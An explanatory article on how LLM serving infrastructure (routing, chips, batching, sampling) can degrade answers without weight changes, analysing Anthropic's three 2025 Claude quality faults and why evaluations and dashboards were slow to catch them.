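# Why production monitoring was slow to catch quality faults in AI serving infrastructure

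## How a served model can get worse without its weights changing

A large language model continues text using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Most users of a large commercial model do not run it themselves. They send requests over the internet to a provider, whose serving infrastructure (the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code) turns each request into a response. A mistake in that infrastructure can make answers worse without changing the weights, as happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025.

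Providers look for such mistakes through production monitoring, the tests and measurements they run on a service while people are using it. Whether monitoring catches a fault depends a good deal on where the fault occurs and how it affects an answer. Following a single request is the easiest way to see both.

### From the user to a server

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts a list of dates. The request first reaches a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming traffic over many machines. The load balancer picks a server pool, a group of servers with the same configuration, and passes the request to one server in it. A model can have several pools. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company kept separate pools for short and long context windows in 2025. A context window is the largest amount of text that a server lets the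 model read at once.

A new routing rule alone can change a model's answers. If the rule sends ordinary requests to a pool configured for another job, the same weights run under settings that nobody intended for those requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists routing errors among the infrastructure changes that affect a model's output, along with compiler optimisations, the choice of chip, and the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips.

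Once the request arrives, software on the server wraps the programmer's message in a template, which marks who is speaking and may add standing instructions. It then cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and produces. Even a tiny change to the template changes the text the model reads. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from its own experiments. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the prompt, so when a round of tests ran past midnight, the prompt for the same question contained different tokens. The researchers measured up to 37.6% divergence between runs that would otherwise have agreed.

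Something similar may explain why copies of the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, have performed differently at different providers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls these discrepancies consistent with differences in templates, serving software and quantization. That explanation is plausible but unproven. Quantization is a borderline case here because it stores the weights themselves at lower precision.

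### Chips, batches and rounding

The server then sends the tokens to its chips. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds: NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The company says it does this for capacity and geographic reach, since it serves millions of users directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so engineers must maintain several versions of what is mathematically the same calculation. Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality on every platform, which is a weaker but more reasonable goal than identical output.

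Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but many models run in a compact 16-bit format (bf16) in which the same effect can easily occur, and generating a single token requires an enormous number of additions. The order of those additions differs between chips because the software for each chip uses whichever order runs fastest on it.

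To measure how much the type of GPU affects a model's output, Cooper and colleagues ran three fairly small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using identical software and four sets of mathematics and science questions. The models always chose the most likely token, so chance played no part. Depending on the model and question set, between 31% and 100% of questions (median about 85%) produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. The text differed because the two most likely tokens were sometimes almost equally likely, and changing the GPU could reverse their order. At about 1% of positions, the most likely token was no more than roughly 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up, and a typical change of GPU shifted that ratio by about 6%. A thousand-token answer would contain around ten such positions. A different choice at any one of them can change the rest of the answer, because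 the model computes each token from the text before it.

Besides the chip, the way a server batches requests can change a model's output. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip's routines adapt their order of addition to the size of the input, so the same request can produce different output depending on which other requests share its batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an LMSYS post on the serving engine SGLang, puts varying batch size first among the sources of differing output. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, batch composition alone changed up to 25% of outputs on the same GPU. A new rule for grouping requests could therefore alter answers without any change to the model or the chips.

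Different text is not necessarily worse, but accuracy does vary. In its comparison of GPU counts, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports standard deviations in accuracy of up to 8.39 percentage points on AIME'24, a small set of competition problems, but of no more than 1.6 points on the larger MATH500 set. This looks like scatter around a stable level, which a provider can tolerate. Removing it slows the computation. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for one method that removes only the batch effect. A compiler fault, by contrast, can return a plainly wrong number. The compiler translates the model's calculation into instructions for a particular chip, and an update to it can bring such a fault into service overnight.

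### Sampling

The calculation ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it to the text and starts again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) examines the consequences for AI agents, where one different token can lead to a different search query or file edit.

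Three settings shape the draw. Temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more probability concentrates on the tokens with the top scores. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold p, and discards the rest. Under either rule, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%.

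An invented example with a vocabulary of five tokens shows the difference. The text so far is "She poured the tea into the".

| Next token | T = 1, no cut-off | T = 0.5, no cut-off | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 40% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 50% |
| mug | 24% | 21.8% | 37.5% | 30% |
| pot | 16% | 9.7% | 0 | 20% |
| glass | 12% | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| sink | 8% | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |

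With p = 0.75, "cup" and "mug" reach only 64% together, so "pot" stays in and brings the total to 80%. Top-p is attractive because it keeps fewer tokens when the model puts most of the probability on a few, and more when the probability is spread out. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that a fixed k keeps gibberish when one token has nearly all the probability, and discards most of the continuations when many are about equally good. Anthropic gives 0.99 or 0.999 as its typical top-p thresholds, and all five tokens in the table would survive either one. In a real vocabulary, such a threshold removes a very long tail of tokens that almost never belong in the sentence.

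This is all ordinary code, separate from the weights, and engineers rewrite it from time to time. It is also harder to write than it looks from the table, because Anthropic's models are so large that each one occupies tens of chips or more. The software has to sort probabilities stored on different chips, and do so quickly for every token. If a rewrite introduced a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token before the draw, "mug" in the example would rise from 24% to 40% and "sink" from 8% to 13% whenever that happened. Most readers wouldn't notice, but in program code, where often only one token is correct, the same bug would break the program.

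Users could once set the temperature, top-p and top-k on any Claude model. AWS's *Request and Response*, Amazon's documentation for Claude on its Bedrock service, gives a default top-p of 0.999 and says top-k is disabled by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if any of the three is set to a non-default value. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library, which the company's *Claude Platform release notes* date to 20 August 2026, dropped the three settings from its methods for sending messages. The provider therefore controls sampling on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a customer who suspects a fault cannot set the temperature to zero to see whether the odd answers persist.

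### Four layers of detection

Anthropic says its usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and small "canary" groups. Together with user reports, these form four layers that should catch a fault.

Internal evaluations are tests in which the provider gives a model a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems with known solutions, and scores its answers. They measure how well the model does those tasks on whichever servers the test happens to use.

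A canary release puts a change on a small share of servers or users before everyone gets it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running reliable services, describes this as a comparison between the part of the service with the change (the canary) and the part without it (the control). In its worked example, a defective version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is only 1%. Engineers who plot the two versions separately see the defect at once. Engineers can therefore use a canary release to detect differences between the old and new versions in whatever quantities they have chosen to compare.

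Aggregate metrics are figures averaged over many requests, which engineers watch on dashboards and use to trigger automatic alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends prioritizing four: latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the service is to full capacity). These metrics cover all traffic continuously and measure how well the infrastructure is running.

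Users can give feedback through a "thumbs down" button in Claude's apps and a bug-reporting command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they also complain in public. This feedback is about the model's answers on real work, but it covers only the problems that someone notices and reports.

### Outages and quality faults

If the server crashes while handling the programmer's request to sort the list of dates, the response carries a status code such as 500, the web's standard signal for a server error. The programmer sees a failure, the error rate rises, and if enough requests fail in the same way, an alert wakes an engineer. If a fault instead disturbs the sampling, the programmer may receive a tidy function with sensible variable names, on time and with status code 200, which means success. The function compares dates as text, so it puts 10 October before 2 October, but the dashboard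 still counts the request as successful.

According to Google's guidance, a response with a success code but the wrong content is an "implicit" error, and catching it takes end-to-end tests. These are fairly simple for a conventional website, since the engineers know what the page should contain. They are harder for a language model, because random sampling and the rounding described above can make two sound answers to the same question differ in nearly every word. A mismatch with yesterday's answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and a person or a program has to judge whether the new answer is good.

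Quality faults are even harder to pin down when they don't affect every request. An intermittent fault degrades some requests but not others that look the same. Anthropic reports that with one of its 2025 faults, a prompt could work perfectly on one request and fail on the next. An input-specific fault appears only under particular conditions, such as long prompts, a certain language or certain batch sizes. The two types overlap, because a fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes may follow a strict rule inside the server but look random to users, who cannot see the batch.

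A fault's affected share, *f*, is the fraction of requests it affects. Even a serious mistake can have a small *f* if it harms only requests that meet several conditions, because the fractions multiply. If a routing error sends one request in 50 to the wrong pool, and only long prompts, a quarter of the traffic, suffer there, then *f* = 1/50 × 1/4, or 0.5%. The affected requests may also be spread unevenly across users. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the earlier ones, so one person can get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague gets none.

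## The three Anthropic faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some Claude users began to report worse answers. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent, and in late August the company opened an investigation, which found three separate faults in its serving infrastructure. On 17 September it published a postmortem explaining what had broken.

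The faults had different causes but overlapped. A routing fault sent short requests to servers configured for very long ones, a corruption fault gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, and a top-k fault sometimes discarded the most likely token. The routing and corruption faults affected Sonnet 4 at the same time for eight days, and the top-k fault may have affected it as well.

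This is Anthropic's own account. Outsiders can check parts of it, such as product launch dates and the behaviour of public software, but the figures for affected requests come from internal records.

### Short requests on long-context servers

Until August 2025, Sonnet 4 could read up to 200,000 tokens at once, and Anthropic was preparing to raise the limit to 1 million (*Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, 2025). On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for the higher limit.

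The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made what Anthropic calls a routine change to load balancing, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it was less than 0.0004%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 16% covers a single hour and the Vertex AI figure covers three weeks, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

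On Bedrock and Vertex AI, the misrouting began within a day of the longer context window's launch. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) announced the feature on 12 August, and Anthropic dates the misrouting on Bedrock from the same day. Vertex AI gained the feature on 26 August, and the misrouting there began on the 27th. Anthropic doesn't draw this connection, but the simplest explanation is that each cloud became vulnerable once it had long-context servers that could receive short requests. On Anthropic's own platform, such servers were receiving users' requests before the feature was released.

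Anthropic has not explained why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. Very long prompts take more computing resources to process, and AWS charged about twice the usual price for input above 200,000 tokens. A server configured for them might therefore use shortcuts to save memory. A Hacker News reader discussing Anthropic's report suggested that the servers might compress their stored record of the earlier text, or let each new token draw on only part of it. Either shortcut could explain the drop in quality, but this was a guess from outside the company.

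Anthropic also estimates that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is compatible with a much smaller affected share, because programmers send many requests. If the chance of misrouting is 0.8% each time and the requests are independent, someone who sends 45 of them has a 30% chance of at least one bad routing:

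$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{45} \approx 0.30$$

The requests were not independent, because sticky routing tended to keep a user on the wrong server. The 30% could include some people who received one poor answer and others who received hundreds. Anthropic has not published how the poor answers were distributed among users.

The words "who made requests during this period" appear to be a later addition. Hacker News readers quoted Anthropic's sentence without them on 17 September, and one objected that a percentage of all users would count subscribers who had not used the product. The added words make clear that the percentage excludes those subscribers.

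Engineers corrected the routing logic and began deploying the fix on 4 September. It reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. The last date is a day after the report was published, so Anthropic either announced the final step in advance or edited this passage too.

### Foreign characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers for the Claude API, which other programs use to access its models. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. According to Anthropic, someone who asked a question in English might have seen the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the reply, and generated code might have contained obvious syntax errors.

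The sampling formula given earlier shows how large such an error is. Suppose a Thai token scores 12 points below the leading English token. At temperature 1, it is about 160,000 times less likely. If a fault raises its score to match the English token's, the two become equally likely. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has not said which step of the calculation went wrong.) Ordinary rounding, by contrast, mostly reverses the order of tokens that were already almost equally likely. A top-p cut-off does not protect against an earlier error, because it removes only tokens with low probabilities.

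The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. It did not affect models served through other companies' clouds. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic the fault affected, only that a small subset of users might have seen something like the Thai greeting.

This was the easiest of the faults to recognise from a single answer, because a reader can see that a Thai word is out of place without knowing what Claude would normally have written. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test takes little compute and should catch the fault if it recurs, but it would miss a stray token that happened to be an English word or ordinary punctuation.

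### The missing top token

The history of the top-k fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers discovered that their code for TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. This is a strange failure, because at that setting the sampling code only has to choose the most likely token. The engineers deployed a workaround and traced the cause in a change they merged the following August.

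The cause was a mismatch in precision. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in bf16, a compact format that keeps eight significant binary digits (between two and three decimal digits). The TPU's vector processor, which does this calculation, natively uses the ordinary 32-bit format, fp32, which keeps 24 binary digits. XLA, the compiler that produces the TPU's instructions, can therefore make a program faster by converting some operations to fp32. A setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this by default.

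Extra precision sounds harmless, but it causes trouble if the program compares a number that it has rounded with one that it has not. An invented example shows how:

1. The model's most likely token has a probability of 0.4512.
2. One operation, running in 32 bits, finds the highest probability and sets it as a threshold. To stay in consideration, a token must have a probability of at least 0.4512.
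3. Another operation reads the same token's probability in bf16. Neighbouring bf16 numbers in this range are 1/512 apart, and the nearest one to 0.4512 is 231/512, or about 0.45117.
4. Since 0.45117 is less than 0.4512, the most likely token fails a test that it should pass by definition.

If the original probability had been 0.4510, bf16 would have rounded it up to the same 0.45117, and the token would have passed. Because the outcome depends on the direction of rounding, tiny changes in the probabilities can make the error appear or disappear. Rounding can also create ties. A second token at 0.4505 would also become 0.45117 in bf16, and an operation using that format could no longer rank the two. Anthropic similarly reports that, in the real fault, operations at different precision levels identified different tokens as the most probable, and that the most probable token sometimes disappeared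 from consideration.

An August 11 change to Anthropic's code included a minimal program that reproduced the mismatch. The compiler was working as designed, so the error was in relying on two precisions to agree. Anthropic then rewrote its sampling code to deal with the precision problem and improve the handling of probabilities at the top-p threshold. Its engineers believed this had removed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. That exposed a second bug, which the workaround had been hiding.

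The second bug was in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the highest probabilities quickly by accepting some mistakes. Its algorithm comes from *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), and was developed at Google for searching large databases. *TPU-KNN* calculates that an exact, general-purpose search could not run efficiently on the chips studied, which included two generations of TPU. The algorithm instead divides the candidates into bins and keeps only the best one from each. An optional second stage sorts the remaining candidates and returns the best *K*.

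The approximation loses a candidate whenever a better one lands in the same bin. Chern and colleagues estimate the expected recall, meaning the average fraction of the true top *K* that the algorithm finds, for *L* bins as

$$\text{expected recall} = \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{K-1}$$

JAX, the Google software library that provides the operation, sets a default recall target of 95%. Finding the 50 most likely tokens at that target takes nearly 1,000 bins, so each bin would hold about 100 tokens if the vocabulary had 100,000. Anthropic has not published its own settings. Lower-ranked tokens are more likely to be lost. With 1,000 bins, the 50th token has about a 5% chance of sharing its bin with a better one, and the second token has a 0.1% chance. The top token has no chance of being lost this way because no better token exists, so the formula gives a recall of exactly 1 when *K* = 1.

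The design can therefore lose an unlikely token but should never lose the most likely one. Anthropic had accepted the approximation on that understanding, in return for a substantial gain in speed. This type of operation can be slow. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), a paper on improving the algorithm, reports that another use of it, selecting the top 2% of a model's internal values, takes nine times as long as the matrix multiplication on a TPU v5e.

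In Anthropic's service, however, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, presumably because the number of other requests in its batch had changed.

The fault was also very hard to study because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that an optimising compiler processes neighbouring operations together, so adding a line to inspect a value can change the compiled instructions and, with them, the error. Anthropic eventually isolated the bug in a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on a CPU, an ordinary computer processor, and sent the program to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm.

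InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests. Such tests automatically compare the output of one piece of code with a known correct answer, whereas the test program that Anthropic published only prints its results. The criticism is reasonable because top-k, unlike most chat replies, has a correct answer. But a few published snippets don't show what other tests the company had, and a unit test would have caught this bug only if it used one of the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it.

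Anthropic first observed the fault on Haiku 3.5, its small model, and rolled back the change there on 4 September. User reports then led it to Opus 3, an older large model, where it rolled back the change on 12 September. It lists these two models under neither of the other two faults. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. It does not give the affected share for any of the three models.

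To fix the fault permanently, Anthropic worked with the XLA team on the compiler, replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, and ran some additional operations in 32-bit precision. Its engineers had found during the investigation that exact top-k no longer had the performance penalty that once made it impractical. The change can slightly affect which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept, and Anthropic said a few users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

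### How long each fault lasted

The time to fix in the table includes both the time before Anthropic recognised a fault and the time spent repairing it. All dates are in 2025.

| Fault | Models | Introduced | Rolled back or fixed | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, Anthropic's own platform | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September (first fix); 16 September (rollout complete) | 30; 42 |
| Routing, Amazon Bedrock | Sonnet 4 | 12 August | 18 September (rollout complete) | 37 |
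| Routing, Vertex AI | Sonnet 4 | 27 August | 16 September (rollout complete) | 20 |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August | 3 |
| Corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Top-k | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 10 or 9 |
| Top-k | Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 18 or 17 |
| Top-k, suspected | Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Precautionary rollback, no date given | Unknown |

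The postmortem gives two dates for the top-k deployment, 25 August in its summary of the fault and 26 August in its detailed account. The later date is more likely, because Anthropic's timeline lists deployments on both days and the one on the 25th introduced the corruption fault. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), also gives 26 August as the start of a fault on Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. It gives 5 September as the end, a day later than the postmortem. InfoQ's description of the fault on Haiku 3.5 as lasting "almost two weeks" is too long by any of these dates.

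Anthropic's text doesn't give a separate detection time for each fault. Detecting the routing fault must have taken most of the 30 days, though, because Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. In a status update on 9 September, Anthropic said it had opened a public incident the week before. It described two resolved faults, whose models and dates match the routing and top-k faults. It did not list the corruption fault, although it had rolled back the change responsible a week earlier, and it said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1.

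### The August notice about Opus 4.1

Anthropic had already reported on 29 August that Opus 4.1's quality had dropped for some requests between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August. IsDown, a service that collects other companies' status notices, preserves the report as *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Users might have seen lower intelligence, malformed responses, or problems with tool use in Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the drop to a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the model, and said that it had reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1.

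*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison, put the incident's duration at 56.5 hours. Willison found Anthropic's notice remarkable because complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded. The "about 9 hours" that IsDown lists for the incident is how long the notice stayed open. Anthropic posted the notice more than a day after the problem on Opus 4.1 had ended.

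This is probably the corruption fault, but that is an inference, because neither the postmortem nor the September status page connects the August notice to it. The dates for Opus 4.1 match, both accounts include Opus 4, and misplaced tokens would be expected to cause malformed responses. The postmortem lists no other fault on Opus 4.1. However, Anthropic was still rolling back the change on Opus 4 on 29 August, but the postmortem dates the end of the corruption on both Opus models to 28 August. The discrepancy may come from an imprecise date in a summary.

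If the two were the same event, Anthropic took 56.5 hours to stop the fault on Opus 4.1 and about eight days to stop it on Sonnet 4. The quicker rollback suggests that a company can end a quality fault within days when the symptoms are obvious and a recent deployment is a likely cause, because engineers can reverse a deployment without understanding the fault it introduced. The longer delay on Sonnet 4 suggests that they did not yet understand this one, since otherwise they would presumably have reversed the change on that model at the same time. Anthropic says that it identified the issue and rolled back the change on 2 September. The routing fault, which grew much worse on 29 August, also made the problem on Sonnet 4 harder to diagnose.

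Engineers may also have been paying more attention to Opus 4.1 that week. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) records a burst of ordinary errors on 27 August, which Anthropic described as similar to an earlier one. Engineers investigating the failed requests could have come across the quality problem too, but this is speculative, and the errors may have had nothing to do with its discovery. IsDown records another burst on 28 August, after the degradation on that model had ended.

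### Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality under load

Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a worse model to save money or computing capacity. The suspicion was understandable, because the company had been short of capacity. In a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ, Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, acknowledged that there had been "capacity and reliability problems" through much of July and August. Anthropic wrote in the postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and attributed the problems users reported to infrastructure bugs alone. In its status update of 9 September, it had made the slightly narrower claim that it never "intentionally" degraded quality because of demand or other factors.

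The details of the three faults support the claim that they were accidents. Dropping the most likely token or inserting Thai into an English answer saves nothing, and sending short requests to servers configured for much longer ones would be an unlikely way to economise. Efficiency did play a part, since a performance optimisation caused the corruption and Anthropic had chosen approximate top-k for its speed. But a company can lower quality by pursuing efficiency without intending to. Anthropic came close to acknowledging this in its August notice, where it wrote that it often made changes to improve efficiency and throughput but always intended to keep the same quality.

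Anthropic's broader denial that it has ever lowered quality under load is harder to assess. The explanations of the three faults don't show that it never did so at other times. To establish that, an outsider would need records of which configuration served each request, or independent measurements taken at both busy and quiet hours.

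## Why internal evaluations did not show the drop

In August 2025, Anthropic's regular evaluations did not capture the drop in quality that users were reporting. Anthropic gave two reasons in its postmortem. Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so an answer can go wrong halfway through and still finish correctly. The company had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores go up and down even when nothing has changed.

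A third reason may be that Anthropic's existing evaluations missed at least part of the route that users' requests took. This is an inference from one of the fixes the company promised, which was to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch problems like the routing fault. People outside the company can mostly only infer how much each reason mattered, because Anthropic has not published the tests it ran that month, the servers it ran them on, or the scores.

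### Tests that never reach the fault

Suppose engineers send 500 programming tasks directly to a server in Sonnet 4's ordinary pool. The routing fault occurred earlier, when the load balancer chose a pool, so it cannot affect any of these tasks. The share of requests affected can therefore be 16% for users but zero in the test, however many tasks the test includes.

If the engineers instead send the tasks through the load balancer in early August, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the chance that at least one goes to the wrong pool is

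$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{500} \approx 0.98$$

provided that the tasks are routed independently. Only about four of the 500 would go astray, which is too few to move the average much, but the bad answers would at least be there to find.

The corruption and top-k faults also occurred only under particular conditions. The middle column of the table comes from Anthropic's account. The right-hand column gives examples of tests in which the fault could not have occurred, and Anthropic has not said whether it used any of them.

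| Fault | What a request needed to be affected | A test with an affected share of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A short prompt to Sonnet 4 that load balancing sent to the long-context pool | Tasks sent directly to the ordinary pool |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, on a misconfigured TPU server for the Claude API | The same models on GPUs or Trainium, or on a TPU server without the misconfiguration |
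| Top-k | Haiku 3.5 (possibly also Sonnet 4 or Opus 3), on a TPU with the new sampling code, at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations | The same model and chip at a batch size that did not trigger the bug |

Batch size is the easiest of these conditions to overlook, because it depends on traffic in production, while on a test server it depends on how the test program submits its tasks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of how token probabilities vary between runs, used batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 to limit computation. That range is reasonable for studying rounding, but a provider that tested only those sizes would miss a bug that appeared only in batches of 24.

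Faults that depend on configuration seem to be common in serving software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved cases from vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs, in which the software returned worse output without an error message. To track down the cause, developers switched settings on and off in more than 60% of the cases, making this one of the two most common methods. It is most useful when a fault appears under some settings but not others.

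Providers have good reasons to test away from production, however. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) notes that a provider can shield its evaluations from changes in traffic by running them on dedicated hardware. Higher numerical precision also makes scores more consistent. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on numerical noise discussed above, tested a small reasoning model on the AIME'24 competition problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in the usual 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit. But dedicated hardware and 32-bit arithmetic both make test conditions less like those of a user's request, so a provider that adopts them may get precise measurements of a configuration that no customer uses.

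### Mistakes that the model repairs

A test that does reach the fault can still miss it if it scores only the final answer. Imagine a fault that corrupts one token in every 20,000 at random, in a service whose responses are 2,000 tokens long. The share of responses containing at least one corrupt token is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

The fault puts an error in nearly one response in ten. If the model recovers from the error nine times in ten, just under 1% of responses fail because of the fault, and the score falls by about one percentage point at most. Users may well notice the errors even when the model recovers.

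A model that puts a stray character in a program might recover by reading the error message, deleting the character and running the program again. A benchmark that checks only the finished program would record the same success as without the fault, although the user has waited through an extra round and perhaps paid for it. Likewise, a mathematics benchmark that checks only the last line of a solution would give full marks to one with a Thai greeting in the middle.

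The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but Jia and Mu (2026) measured something similar in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, then got the final answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school-level word problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

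At these rates, the imaginary fault would make about 0.4% of otherwise correct answers wrong on GSM8K and about 3.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The same fault could therefore be about ten times as visible on one benchmark as on the other.

That comparison is a little unfair because Jia and Mu mostly altered numbers in the word problems and claims in the other sets, so they also ran matched tests. Altering claims in the word problems led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while altering numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. How difficult the problem was for the model mattered far more than the type of alteration. The word "recovery" can also overstate what happens on easy problems. In 94.5% of the GSM8K cases, by their automated classification, the model carried on as if the altered step were not there.

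Other experiments had mixed results. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested corrected some of the errors inserted into its reasoning, but that all except DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, still lost meaningful accuracy. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports worse results for four open-weight models, whose solve rates stayed below 40% even when the location of an error was known.

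The damage also depends on when a fault occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped individual bits while three open-weight models worked on 13 kinds of task. Faults did more harm while the model was processing the prompt or producing its first token than later, which makes sense because later tokens depend on those stages.

None of these experiments tested Claude, which may well have recovered more often than Gemma did. A false but fluent statement is also probably harder for a model to detect than a foreign word or a missing bracket. Recovery explains the 2025 corruption and top-k faults, which damaged individual tokens, better than it explains the routing fault. In that fault, the wrong type of server produced the entire response, so the mistakes may not have been isolated.

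A provider could also score a model's work before the final answer, for instance by counting syntax errors, repeated attempts or unexpected characters. A model that has to repair its mistakes writes more, but response length also varies widely for other reasons. When Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models on AIME'24 with no fault present, the length of the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across 12 hardware and batch settings.

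### Sampling error

In its advice to teams that build AI agents, Anthropic warns that those without evaluations cannot distinguish real regressions from noise. Teams with evaluations can have the same trouble, because a benchmark score is only an estimate. If a model has a true accuracy of *p* and answers *N* independent tasks, the standard error of its score (roughly, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) is

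$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 2,000 tasks has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, since both are uncertain. Two separate tests of an unchanged model could easily differ by two points, so a one-point loss like the one in the token example would not stand out from ordinary variation.

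*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this uncertainty. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, because another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

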